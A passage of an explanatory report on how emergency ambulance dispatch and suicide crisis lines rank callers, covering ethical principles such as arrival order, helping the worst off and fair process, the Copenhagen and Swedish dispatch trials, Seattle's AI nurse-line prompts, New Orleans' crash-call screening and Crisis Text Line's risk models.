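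John and Millum nonetheless think arrival order is a good rule for people with similar needs. Staff can start helping at once, whereas they can't hold a lottery until a batch of people has gathered. Making everyone join the same line also expresses their equal standing, and serving them in order makes waits as equal as possible without lengthening the total. In their example, six patients join a transplant list over three days, two each day, and one organ arrives per day. In arrival order they wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days, which still total nine days but are less equal.

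Persad and colleagues exclude arrival order from their scheme because it favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel quickly and can queue without losing pay or leaving children alone. John and Millum reply that allocators can often correct such advantages, and that lotteries have the same problem when rich patients join several transplant lists to get more chances.

People can join a phone queue without travelling, but the queue is still unfair. The 988 Lifeline's limits on local waits don't cover people who ask for help in Spanish. An old man who falls and takes an hour to reach the phone joins the queue an hour late. John and Millum accept that someone has to choose when waiting begins, and say that allocators should pick the starting point that best serves efficiency, equality and fairness. Emergencies arrive one at a time, so arrival order is more practical than a lottery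 for ordering callers of similar urgency. None of these arguments supports sending the crew to C, whose need is far smaller than B's.

### Past use and responsibility

Some people would make a caller wait longer for having used the service often, or for having caused the emergency. They argue that someone who has had ten ambulances this year has already used more than their fair share, and that people should bear some of the consequences of their own choices. Symons (2019), in *Meeting needs and respecting persons*, cites a long debate over whether responsibility for heavy drinking should affect who gets a new liver.

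Persad and colleagues object that rules like this require intrusive and demeaning inquiries. They cite the committees that rationed kidney dialysis in Seattle in the 1960s, which considered patients' social worth and favoured parents and churchgoers. Ambulance call-takers would have to decide within a minute whether an overdose was reckless, accidental or a suicide attempt. The penalty could also be large. If the crew went to A because B was a frequent caller, B would lose 15 points of survival so that A could gain five.

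A service can use a caller's history as evidence of risk without treating past use as a fault. A pattern of calls that turned out to be minor may lower the estimated risk of the next one, while repeated calls about suicide may raise it. Fairness over a whole life may even favour the frequent caller. Parfit argues that past suffering counts when deciding who is worst off, and that people who have suffered more have a stronger claim to be spared more suffering. Someone who rings a crisis line every week may have had a much worse year than someone ringing for the first time.

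### Combining principles, and the place of age and disability

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. Their complete lives system combines youngest first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries. Only in public health emergencies, it also gives priority to people who can help save others, such as vaccine workers. It excludes arrival order and sickest first. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the highest priority. Adolescents come ahead of infants because they have already received years of care and education and have formed plans that they need a full life to carry out.

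Persad and colleagues designed the complete lives system for persistently scarce, life-saving treatments such as organs, and they say that applying it to health care as a whole would be premature. They describe it as a framework, not an algorithm, and don't specify how much weight each principle has. If A is 25, and B is 85 but more likely to survive with treatment, youngest first and prognosis measured in life-years both favour A, while saving the most lives favours B. Software that ranks a queue needs exact weights to choose between them.

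Supporters of giving younger people priority answer the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone passes through every age. A 65-year-old who loses priority to a 25-year-old was once 25, whereas priority by race or sex would favour the same people all their lives. This defence is strongest for a treatment that decides whether someone lives for decades, and much weaker for a crisis line or a broken hip, where the choice mostly affects who suffers longer. A risk score can also include age as evidence of danger, since an 85-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to die after the same fall. Under the principle of helping the worst off first, this use of age moves older people up the queue.

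Disability raises a similar problem when a service measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. One scale that Persad and colleagues cite values a year with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of a healthy one. Suppose B uses a wheelchair, and an ambulance would raise B's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. Another caller has the same life expectancy, doesn't use a wheelchair and would gain 13 points. The adjustment reduces B's gain to 12.75, so the other caller gets the ambulance even though B would benefit more. Persad and colleagues object that a person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. John, Millum and Wasserman, in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People With Disabilities*, argue that giving moderate extra priority to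 the worse off avoids the discrimination. A queue can avoid much of the difficulty by counting the deaths and serious injuries that help would prevent, without rating people's quality of life afterwards. Disability can still count as evidence of urgency, for example when someone on a home ventilator loses power.

### Promises, near-ties and waiting caps

**Overtaking someone who expects help.** Taurek allowed that a promise might justify saving one person instead of five. John and Millum add that allocators who announce a rule commit themselves to the people who queue under it, and have strong reasons to keep to it. Whether a service wrongs C by sending the crew to B therefore depends partly on what it told C. The service breaks its word if the call-taker said that the next ambulance was C's, but not if the call-taker said that more urgent calls would go first. The promise may also have stopped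 C from getting a lift to hospital, which harms C even if C's risk is small. B's 15 points probably justify breaking the promise, but the service should then ring C back at once so that C can make other plans.

**Tiny differences in score.** Suppose help now would cut one caller's risk of death by 12.4 points and another's by 12.1. Always choosing the larger gain saves three more lives per thousand such pairs than always choosing the smaller, and 1.5 more than a coin toss. Few models are accurate enough to detect that difference. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor accepts that the number of people saved matters but thinks a coin toss can still be right when the numbers are nearly equal, as with groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. The case for a coin toss is stronger when the choice is repeated. John and Millum point out that choosing by alphabetical order might be fair once but,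 if repeated, would always disadvantage the same people. Similarly, if some feature of a person's speech or address slightly lowers their score, an exact ranking always puts them behind otherwise equal callers.

Grouping people into priority bands avoids ranking them by small differences in score. Near the edge of a band, though, a tenth of a point can still mean a long wait, so staff need to look at those cases more carefully.

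A waiting cap is hard to justify. In the service with one counsellor, it adds as many total minutes to flagged callers' waits as it removes from everyone else's, and each minute of waiting harms a flagged caller about eight times as much on average. If harm builds up steadily, the cap therefore does about eight times as much harm as it prevents. If John and Millum are right that waiting creates no claim in itself, defenders of the cap also can't argue that people who have waited a long time have earned their turn.

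Defenders of a cap on waiting times can argue instead that the harm from waiting grows faster over time. A fifth hour on the floor after a fall may be far more dangerous than the first, and by then the person is one of the worst off. For the cap to prevent as much harm as it causes in this example, a minute's wait would have to be about eight times as harmful to someone who has reached the cap as an early minute is. That is believable for a frail person on a cold floor but not for someone who wants advice about a rash.

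A cap also limits how long the service's own mistakes can last. Fifteen of the 825 unflagged callers are urgent, and their scores become less reliable as they wait. However, having a nurse or counsellor check on long waiters would find the urgent ones without moving everyone else up. Taurek's idea of advance agreement also gives the cap some support. People who didn't know their place in a future queue might accept a slightly higher average risk to rule out an endless wait, much as they buy insurance.

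These arguments support a cap on waiting time that triggers a fresh assessment and gives people who have waited a long time priority over others with similar needs, but not over people in much greater danger. In the ambulance case, a cap that sent the crew to C instead of B would prevent one death per hundred cases but allow 15 that going to B would have prevented.

### Fair process as an answer to disagreement

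Thoughtful people who know all these arguments still disagree. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, writing in the 1990s about the limits that US health insurers set on treatment, proposed that a fair process could make such decisions legitimate even for people who think them mistaken. They called their proposal accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

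- The organisation makes its decisions, and the reasons for them, public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- People can challenge decisions, and the organisation revises them in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Some form of regulation, voluntary or public, ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

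An ambulance service that followed this approach would publish the rule that sends the crew to B and explain that it saves more lives than the alternatives. It would hear objections from patients with conditions like A's and let an outside body check that dispatchers followed the rule. A's family might still disagree with the rule, but they would know why the service had adopted it and how to argue for a change.

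Persad and colleagues agree that an allocation system must be open to public understanding, discussion and revision. They doubt that some points systems for transplants meet this standard, because the public can't easily follow them, and a risk score built from hundreds of variables would raise the same doubt. They also insist that fair procedure can't guarantee a just result. In the ambulance case, fair-minded people accept both the greatest danger and the greatest benefit as relevant reasons, so a service could satisfy all four conditions and send the crew to either A or B. The second condition also depends on a moral judgement about which reasons count, and that is often what people disagree about.

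Who takes part in choosing the rules also matters. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, discuss a proposal that a mental health centre should see its newest referrals first. They find it original but think it shares the difficulties of other rules that experts deduce from principles. A crisis service that wants to consult more widely will struggle to reach some of the people most affected, since many callers are anonymous and some contact it only once.

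Appeals are a particular problem for crisis queues because a caller may be in danger within the hour, whereas an insurer can take several weeks to reconsider a refused treatment. Few callers can challenge their place in time for it to matter, and most never learn what it was. A service can hear appeals about its rule and review past cases, but only a staff member with the authority to override the ranking can correct a mistake during the wait.

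## Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

Two randomised trials have tested software that advises ambulance dispatchers, who could override it in both. The Copenhagen trial used a model designed to detect cardiac arrests during the call. In the Swedish trial, a model recommended which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. This is the most direct test so far of ranking a crisis queue by software. Some American cities use comparable tools daily without having run a trial first.

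### How software raises an alert during a call

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through compressions and send the fastest crew. But callers are frightened, and many mistake the gasping that can follow an arrest for normal breathing.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the Copenhagen model, which recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far in the call. In an invented example, a woman says that her husband has collapsed, and the probability rises from 1% to only 15%, because most people who collapse have fainted or fallen. It reaches 40% when she adds that he won't wake up, and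 passes 70% when she mentions a strange snoring noise. Once the probability crosses a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

A call needs to cross the threshold only once to trigger an alert. Calls about a cardiac arrest lasted nearly seven minutes on average, so the model had about 400 chances to raise one. A lower threshold would produce alerts earlier in the call, when the caller has said less, and more of them would be wrong.

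### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are 70% nurses and 30% paramedics. From September 2018 to December 2019, each time an AI model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it silently. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, the protocol required them to send an ambulance and a car with a doctor immediately.

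The researchers randomised 5,242 alerts, then checked the calls against the Danish cardiac arrest register and excluded 4,588, nearly always because no arrest had taken place. Of the 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't. A difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the alerts had no effect (P = .15). In both groups, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 1.7 minutes into the call and began instructions for chest compressions after about two and a half minutes.

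Yet the model was better at detecting arrests. The next table compares the two on the 169,049 calls the model processed, 1,110 of which concerned an arrest.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (arrests caught) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value (alerts or suspicions that were right) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Only about one call in 150 was for a cardiac arrest, so even a 2.6% false-alarm rate produced more than four false alerts for every true one.

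### Why a better detector changed nothing

Blomberg and colleagues attributed the result mainly to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. In the alert group, dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests despite the warning on their screens. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised all 318, and about 20 seconds sooner on average. They took 20 seconds to recognise an arrest after seeing the alert, and dispatchers in the other group took 22 seconds after the moment when the hidden alert would have appeared, so the alerts seem to have had little effect on their pace.

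A second reason is that the model largely catches arrests that callers describe clearly, and dispatchers catch those too. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, the gap between model and dispatchers in their earlier study. But only arrests that the model had flagged entered the trial, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points. A detector can be much better than staff overall and still add little if both succeed on the same calls.

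Ignoring the alerts was also fairly reasonable. The whole centre received about five a day, and about one of those was correct. A dispatcher who gets an alert every few shifts, usually a false one, has little chance to learn when to trust it. The researchers regretted not training the dispatchers more. They also noted that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit.

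Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that had triggered an alert, whether or not the alert was shown to them. Catching them all by acting on every alert would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra dispatches for each extra arrest caught. Since an untreated arrest is almost always fatal, many people would accept that ratio, but each of those ambulances would have been unavailable to someone else for a while. Copenhagen could have gained most of the benefit by having the alert tell dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was breathing normally, which would take a few seconds when the alert was wrong.

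The software also failed to process 25.3% of the 226,130 calls the service received during the study because its servers were too small. The failures affected arrests and other calls equally, so they didn't bias the comparison between the two groups, and the researchers ran the trial for longer. But the failures would matter a good deal to a service that relied on the model. If the arrests in unprocessed calls count as missed, the model's sensitivity drops from 85% to about 63%, well below that of the dispatchers.

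This model dates from 2018, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what current software can detect. Dispatchers' responses to an alert that is usually wrong have probably changed much less.

### Choosing between patients who are already waiting

Detecting a cardiac arrest moves a caller into the top priority class, but it doesn't help a dispatcher with one free ambulance choose between two patients in the same lower class. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in the MADLAD trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. The trial took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions of central Sweden with about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours.

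Nurses in both regions answer the calls, and a rule-based program helps them set each patient's priority. Ambulances use lights and sirens for priority 1 calls. The trial covered adults at priority 2, who need an ambulance but can wait for one. Most shortages affect this group, because the centres usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the next priority 1 call.

When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher ticked their names and pressed a button. The software then randomly assigned the situation to one of two arms. In the first, it marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the second, it calculated the scores but hid them. In both arms, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing which patient would get the ambulance.

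Dispatchers excluded cases in which something other than medical risk would decide who got help first, such as when one patient was lying outdoors in the cold or the calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart. The trial therefore tested ranking by medical risk among people who had waited for similar lengths of time. It offers no evidence on how to weigh a sicker new caller against someone who has been waiting for hours, which is the conflict a cap on waiting time is meant to resolve.

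### What the score predicted and how the researchers marked it

The model used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Of its 2,367 variables, 1,432 recorded words and word pairs in the staff's typed notes, 861 recorded answers to the nurses' standard questions, and the rest covered details such as age, sex, location and time of day.

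No record states who needed an ambulance most, so the researchers trained the model on four proxy outcomes and combined the four probabilities into one score:

- The crew's first check finds something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness (weight 4).
- The crew drives the patient to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2).
- The crew treats the patient on the way, for example with oxygen or medication, or warns the hospital in advance (weight 1).
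- The hospital admits the patient within 72 hours, or the patient dies within 30 days (weight 1).

Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of the first outcome, 5% of the second, 40% of the third and 50% of the fourth. The weighted total is 2.2. A second patient has chances of 10%, 5%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 1.9. The first patient gets priority, although the second is much more likely to be admitted to hospital. The weights favour people who may be unstable when the crew arrives, so this score, like most risk scores, prioritises the worst off.

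Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by a separate measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness into a number that rises as they become more abnormal. Crews took the vital signs on arrival without knowing which arm the patient was in. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS or if the scores were tied.

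The researchers had good reasons to use a separate measure. Some of the four outcomes depend on staff decisions, such as whether to switch on the siren. Dispatchers may also have had a different but equally sensible idea of need, so judging them on the outcomes the model was trained to predict would have given it an unfair advantage. The separation isn't complete, however, because the researchers chose the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the combined score behave like NEWS in older data. NEWS also leaves out things a dispatcher might care about, such as the agony a patient with a broken hip can be in while their vital signs are nearly normal.

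### The Swedish result

The patient with the highest NEWS got the first ambulance in 68.3% of situations when dispatchers saw the score and in 62.5% when they didn't, a difference of one more correct choice in about 17 situations. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, partly because of ties and because most situations involved only two patients. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by about seven percentage points without the score and by nearly 13 with it.

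Spangler and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 1.28, meaning the odds of a correct choice (correct choices divided by incorrect ones) were 28% higher with the score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.63. At the lower end the score has no effect, and at the upper end it would raise the share of correct choices from 62.5% to about 73%. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with repeated, partly random estimates. They found that changing only the starting number for the random draws could move the p-value to either side of 0.05, and they ask readers not to treat the result as a simple yes or no.

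A larger trial would have narrowed the interval. The researchers planned to analyse 1,500 situations but had 1,245 when recruitment ended in December 2024, after nearly four years. They stopped then because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a deadline reduces precision but doesn't exaggerate the effect, whereas stopping at the first favourable result tends to. Dispatchers had entered 1,845 situations. The researchers removed 350 in which no ambulance left before the dispatcher ran another comparison with the same patients, and 250 in which a patient later declined to take part.

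Results on two secondary measures were in the same direction. At the first site, the patient with the worst combined result on the four outcomes got the first ambulance in 69.6% of situations with the score and 63.0% without. The average gap in NEWS between the patient who went first and those who waited was 1.08 points with the score and 0.62 without, though that difference could be due to chance (P = .086). These results show that the first ambulance went to a sicker patient somewhat more often, but not that patients recovered better.

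The researchers also maintained the model during the trial, so a service could not assume that it would stay accurate if left alone. A monitoring committee tracked how closely the risk scores matched NEWS, without looking at which arm patients were in, and thought early on that the match might be getting worse. The researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021, and again in June 2024 when the second region joined. They found no steady decline between updates.

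### When dispatchers followed the score

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch, first patient | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median dispatch time, first patient | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
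| Median dispatch time, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Without the score, dispatchers agreed with the model only 54% of the time, compared with a little under half if they had picked at random between the two or three patients. This left plenty of room for the score to change their choices, and it did. The sharpest difference from Copenhagen is that staff there already agreed with the model on nine in ten flagged arrests.

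Dispatchers overrode the model's score in about a fifth of situations. If they had always followed it, the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS) would have gone first 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%. Because the whole gap comes from the overrides, the model must have picked the patient with the highest NEWS about 20 percentage points more often than dispatchers did in those situations. The overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, since the analysis wasn't planned in advance and dispatchers may have considered things that vital signs don't capture, such as pain. But if a service wants the patient with the highest NEWS to go first, its dispatchers overrode the score too often.

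Dispatchers followed red recommendations about as often as orange ones (81.7% and 80.3% of the time), although the model's pick had the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 78.5% of red situations and only 67.4% of orange ones. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if the model decided the red cases and dispatchers the orange ones, the patient with the highest NEWS would be chosen 71.8% of the time, which was no better than following the model throughout.

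Dispatchers who could see the score also sent the first ambulance sooner, 96 seconds after starting a comparison rather than 202. That matters in a busy centre, because sorting calls takes up dispatchers' capacity. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the median wait across all patients was the same in both arms, as expected from a tool that adds no ambulances.

The dispatchers seem to have wanted the scores. The software assigned situations to the two arms with equal odds, yet 969 landed in the arm with the score and 876 in the arm without. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers tried again when they got no score. To prevent this, they had written code to keep repeated comparisons of the same patients in the same arm, but adding a patient to the comparison bypassed it. Patients in the two arms were similar in age and sex, so the effect on the result was probably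 small.

The way each tool fitted into dispatchers' work may explain the different outcomes in Copenhagen and Sweden. An arrest alert interrupts a conversation, is usually false, and ties up another ambulance if the dispatcher acts on it. The Swedish score appeared when the dispatcher requested it, and following it required no extra ambulance because one was about to leave anyway. This is a reason to expect more from software that orders a list than from software that raises alarms, but a tentative one, because the Swedish effect is barely distinguishable from zero and covers only low-priority patients at centres where nurses take the calls.

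### Seattle's prompts to the nurse line

Seattle's software influences whether a caller stays in the ambulance queue at all, which is a more consequential decision. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, traced how the city's Fire Department came to use a program from Corti, a Danish company. Danish researchers had tested Corti's software on cardiac arrest calls. The department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. The department first used the software to check completed calls, because its staff could review only a small share of them.

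In 2022 the department began transferring some callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas employed by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic or order an ambulance. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department also exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its response-time standards that year and stopped tracking them. A caller sent to the nurse line can wait hours for an ambulance, and the city doesn't know how often that happens.

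In 2022, dispatchers transferred Pamela Hogan, 71, to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called 911 back several times, but she never received care and later died. Her estate sued the city and the contractor, and the contractor settled in the summer of 2026. Her case shows what can happen to a caller who is sent to the nurse line by mistake, and the rules that allowed it still apply. Hogan's case came before the live AI prompts, so it is not evidence against them.

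The live prompts began in December 2023. Corti's software now analyses every medical call to 911, and when a call looks suitable for the nurse line, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests a transfer. Dispatchers decide whether to transfer the call, and the department doesn't penalise those who ignore a prompt. In a 2024 press release, Corti quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the software with a 50% rise in transfers. The department later corrected the figure to 32%.

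That rise is good news if the extra callers needed only advice, because the prompts then freed ambulances for sicker people. If some of them needed an ambulance, the prompts put those people into an unmonitored queue with no time limit. To find out, the city would need to know what happened to each caller after the transfer and compare them with similar callers whom dispatchers kept. In May 2026 the department, which was paying about $260,000 a year for the software, had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

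The department had also hoped to reduce the differences between dispatchers, some of whom transferred many more callers than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened, so a caller's chance of reaching the nurse line still depends on who picks up. Sayre, who had also been a researcher on the Copenhagen trial, nonetheless considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls. The results that Seattle has made public don't support that step, because an increase in transfers is evidence that dispatchers respond to prompts, not that the prompts are right.

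Software can prompt a transfer without AI. At CONFIRE, a fire dispatch agency in California, the dispatch system prompts staff whenever a call meets fixed criteria for the agency's own nurse line. CONFIRE also reports why dispatchers kept eligible callers instead of transferring them, and its policy excludes people in public places and children without an adult. Fixed criteria are easier to inspect than a model that responds to a caller's words, pace and tone, and Seattle has published no comparison showing what it gains from the more complicated method.

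### What Seattle told the public

For more than two years the Fire Department used the AI without telling callers or putting it through a public review. It confirmed the practice in late May 2026, two months after Beekman began asking. The Urbanist, a local news site, had described a Fire Department test of Corti on non-emergency calls as one of the city's AI pilots, but 911 callers were unlikely to know that, and the department did not mention it on its website. The city also had not assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice.

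At the start, in 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that using AI on medical calls carried risks for equity, and recommended precautions that included telling the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), which reprinted a Seattle Times story in November. The memo warned of bias linked to accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The recommendations seem to have had little effect, and experts have since called on the department to suspend the software until someone completes a public evaluation.

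At a city council hearing in September 2026, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but gave no details. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by the nurses and perhaps set time limits for them. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, replied that such callers "are now out of our system" and that any change would need the contractor's agreement, because the company had signed a new five-year contract the year before. Some other cities with nurse lines do track these waits. Tracking them would protect callers whether or not the AI prompts stay, since human dispatchers can also transfer the wrong person.

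Seattle Fire Department has been more open about a second Corti product. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which ambulance crews use an app to transcribe their conversations with patients. Crews tell patients about the app beforehand, and patients can refuse it. The assessment doesn't cover the live prompts, which have more influence over whether an ambulance comes.

### Screening out duplicate calls in New Orleans

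In August 2026 a Louisiana newspaper wrongly reported that New Orleans would replace its human 911 operators with AI. National outlets repeated the claim, and the newspaper corrected it, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Fasold, the director of the city's 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), wrote in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the agency had used an AI tool for two years, but only on a narrow category of calls about car crashes.

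The tool addresses the high volume of emergency calls. A single crash in the city typically brings 20 or more calls, according to WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that operators take more than a thousand emergency calls a day. Under the conditions given in OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, the AI answers a call only if someone has already reported a crash, responders know about it, all operators are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

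If 19 of 20 calls repeat the information in the first, keeping them from reaching operators removes work from the queue and, unlike reordering, shortens the wait for everyone.

The weak point is the 200-metre rule. A circle with that radius covers more than 12 hectares, which in a dense neighbourhood can hold hundreds of homes. According to OPCD, the system selects calls by location, before anyone knows what they are about, so a man having a heart attack in a house near the crash could also reach the AI. He would not lose his place with an operator, since none was free, and talking to the AI at once may be better than listening to a recording. But he would depend on the AI to reliably recognise that his call is about something else and pass him on. The same goes for a bystander who has noticed a child trapped in one of the cars. The useful statistics would be how often callers with a new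 emergency reach the AI and how long they then take to reach a person.

### How far call centres have gone

The 42% of 911 centres in the survey that Carey reported on 3 December 2026 includes both centres that rely on AI daily and centres that are still looking into it, so the share using AI on live calls must be lower, perhaps far lower. Respondents broadly agreed that AI would never replace human staff. An earlier survey by Carbyne, which sells software to emergency call centres, found that 86% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI helping to take calls and that only 4% of centres used automated screening, according to EMS1. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 4% and 42% does not measure growth.

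Much of the current use of AI in emergency call centres has little to do with deciding who gets help first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes a centre in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where software detects keywords and alerts a supervisor, who can then listen to the call live. A district in north central Texas was testing a program that flags call-takers who have handled several tragic calls or spent a long time on a stressful one.

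AI has taken over whole calls on non-emergency lines. The US 911 programme's *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes how one system handles calls about storms. It asks callers why they are calling and compares the answer with a list of phrases. If it finds a match, it asks whether the call is about a storm. Callers who say no go to a human. Those who say yes can get a text message with a link for reporting the problem online, and the call ends. The second question is a simple safeguard that lets callers the software has misunderstood reach a person. Two counties near Seattle, Snohomish and Kitsap, have also begun using AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish has added an AI assistant for staff on emergency calls.

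Carbyne's respondents said that at 79% of centres the same people answer both emergency and non-emergency calls. Relieving them of routine calls therefore shortens waits on the emergency line too, much as hiring would. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, calls AI tools essential for 911 centres facing more calls with fewer staff. Its paper draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, who can describe what they have installed and why they like it. Only a centre's own records can show whether callers get help sooner, and Seattle has not published any after nearly three years of live prompts.

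## Suicide and crisis lines

A text line can rank people before anyone answers, because they write something about their problem while they wait. A phone line usually has no such information until a counsellor picks up. Crisis Text Line has ranked texters since it opened, first with its word list and later with trained models. No randomised trial like the two in ambulance dispatch appears to have tested a ranked crisis line. The evidence consists of the charity's own figures and studies that measure how well a model sorts past conversations.

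### How Crisis Text Line ranks its queue

While a texter waits, the model estimates their risk from their first few messages, and the system puts the riskiest conversations at the top of the counsellors' queue. The 2017 model was designed to identify texters at imminent risk, which the charity defines by desire, plan, means and a 24-hour timeframe. Counsellors establish those four things by asking, so the model has to predict the texter's later answers from the opening messages.

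Crisis Text Line built that model on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word or phrase goes with an outcome:

PMI = log₂ (share of high-risk conversations containing the phrase ÷ share of all conversations containing it)

Suppose "whole bottle" appears in 2% of all conversations and 8% of high-risk ones. The ratio is 4, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is 2, and the phrase counts towards high risk. If "died by suicide" appears in 3% of both, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0, so the phrase does not count towards high risk, although the old word list would have flagged it. The real model stopped flagging some people who were grieving for a friend, and it flagged a texter the list had missed, who had swallowed a bottle of ibuprofen.

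On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. These are relative changes, so if the list had missed 30% of the texters at imminent risk, the model would still have missed 26%. The charity also reported 90.2% accuracy, but if one texter in ten was at high risk, a model that flagged nobody would have been 90% accurate.

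Deep neural networks later replaced this model. They learned from conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", a tag that probably covered more people than those with a plan for the next 24 hours. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a rush of texters on 1 December 2017, when a person who had overdosed on lithium got a reply within 20 seconds and emergency services found them within the hour. The charity said the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and that it could now serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

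Both claims date from the late 2010s and omit figures needed to interpret them. The 86% is a sensitivity reported without a false-alarm rate, and the 94% has no earlier figure to compare with. The 94% may also cover only the texters whom the model flagged. If so, the two figures together imply a quick reply for 81% of the people in severe danger, and it is unknown how long the 14% missed by the model waited.

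Swaminathan and colleagues' study of a telehealth company reports that the model cut the median wait of Crisis Text Line's high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. Before the change, a quarter of these texters waited more than 35 minutes; afterwards, a quarter waited more than 11. Ranking is meant to shorten these longest waits. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the line's staffing or traffic may have changed too.

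Outside researchers have used the charity's data without testing its ranking. Szlyk, Roth and Garcia-Perdomo, in *Engagement with crisis text line among subgroups of users who reported suicidality*, sorted 153,514 conversations from 2013 to 2017 by the problems people raised. Most people who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour had similar problems however often they texted, which is a reason not to assume frequent texters are in less danger. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, trained a new model to predict which conversations would end with a call to emergency services. No independent evaluation of the live queue seems to exist.

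### How accurate crisis-message models are

Hong Kong's Open Up service also reads messages before it connects people to a counsellor, according to the South China Morning Post's *University of Hong Kong expert using AI to help young people*. *Detecting suicide risk using knowledge-aware natural language processing and counseling service data* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) comes partly from the research centre of Paul Yip, whose team is behind Open Up. The paper's model caught 87% of crisis cases, and 65% of its flags were right, according to Swaminathan and colleagues. Those rates imply that about one case in nine was a crisis.

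*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis chat app that serves Utah and some people in neighbouring states. SafeUT's counsellors, who are clinical social workers, had rated about 15% of the conversations above low risk. A neural network flagged 62% of those conversations, and 60% of its flags were correct. A simpler model that counted words flagged 40%, and 76% of its flags were correct.

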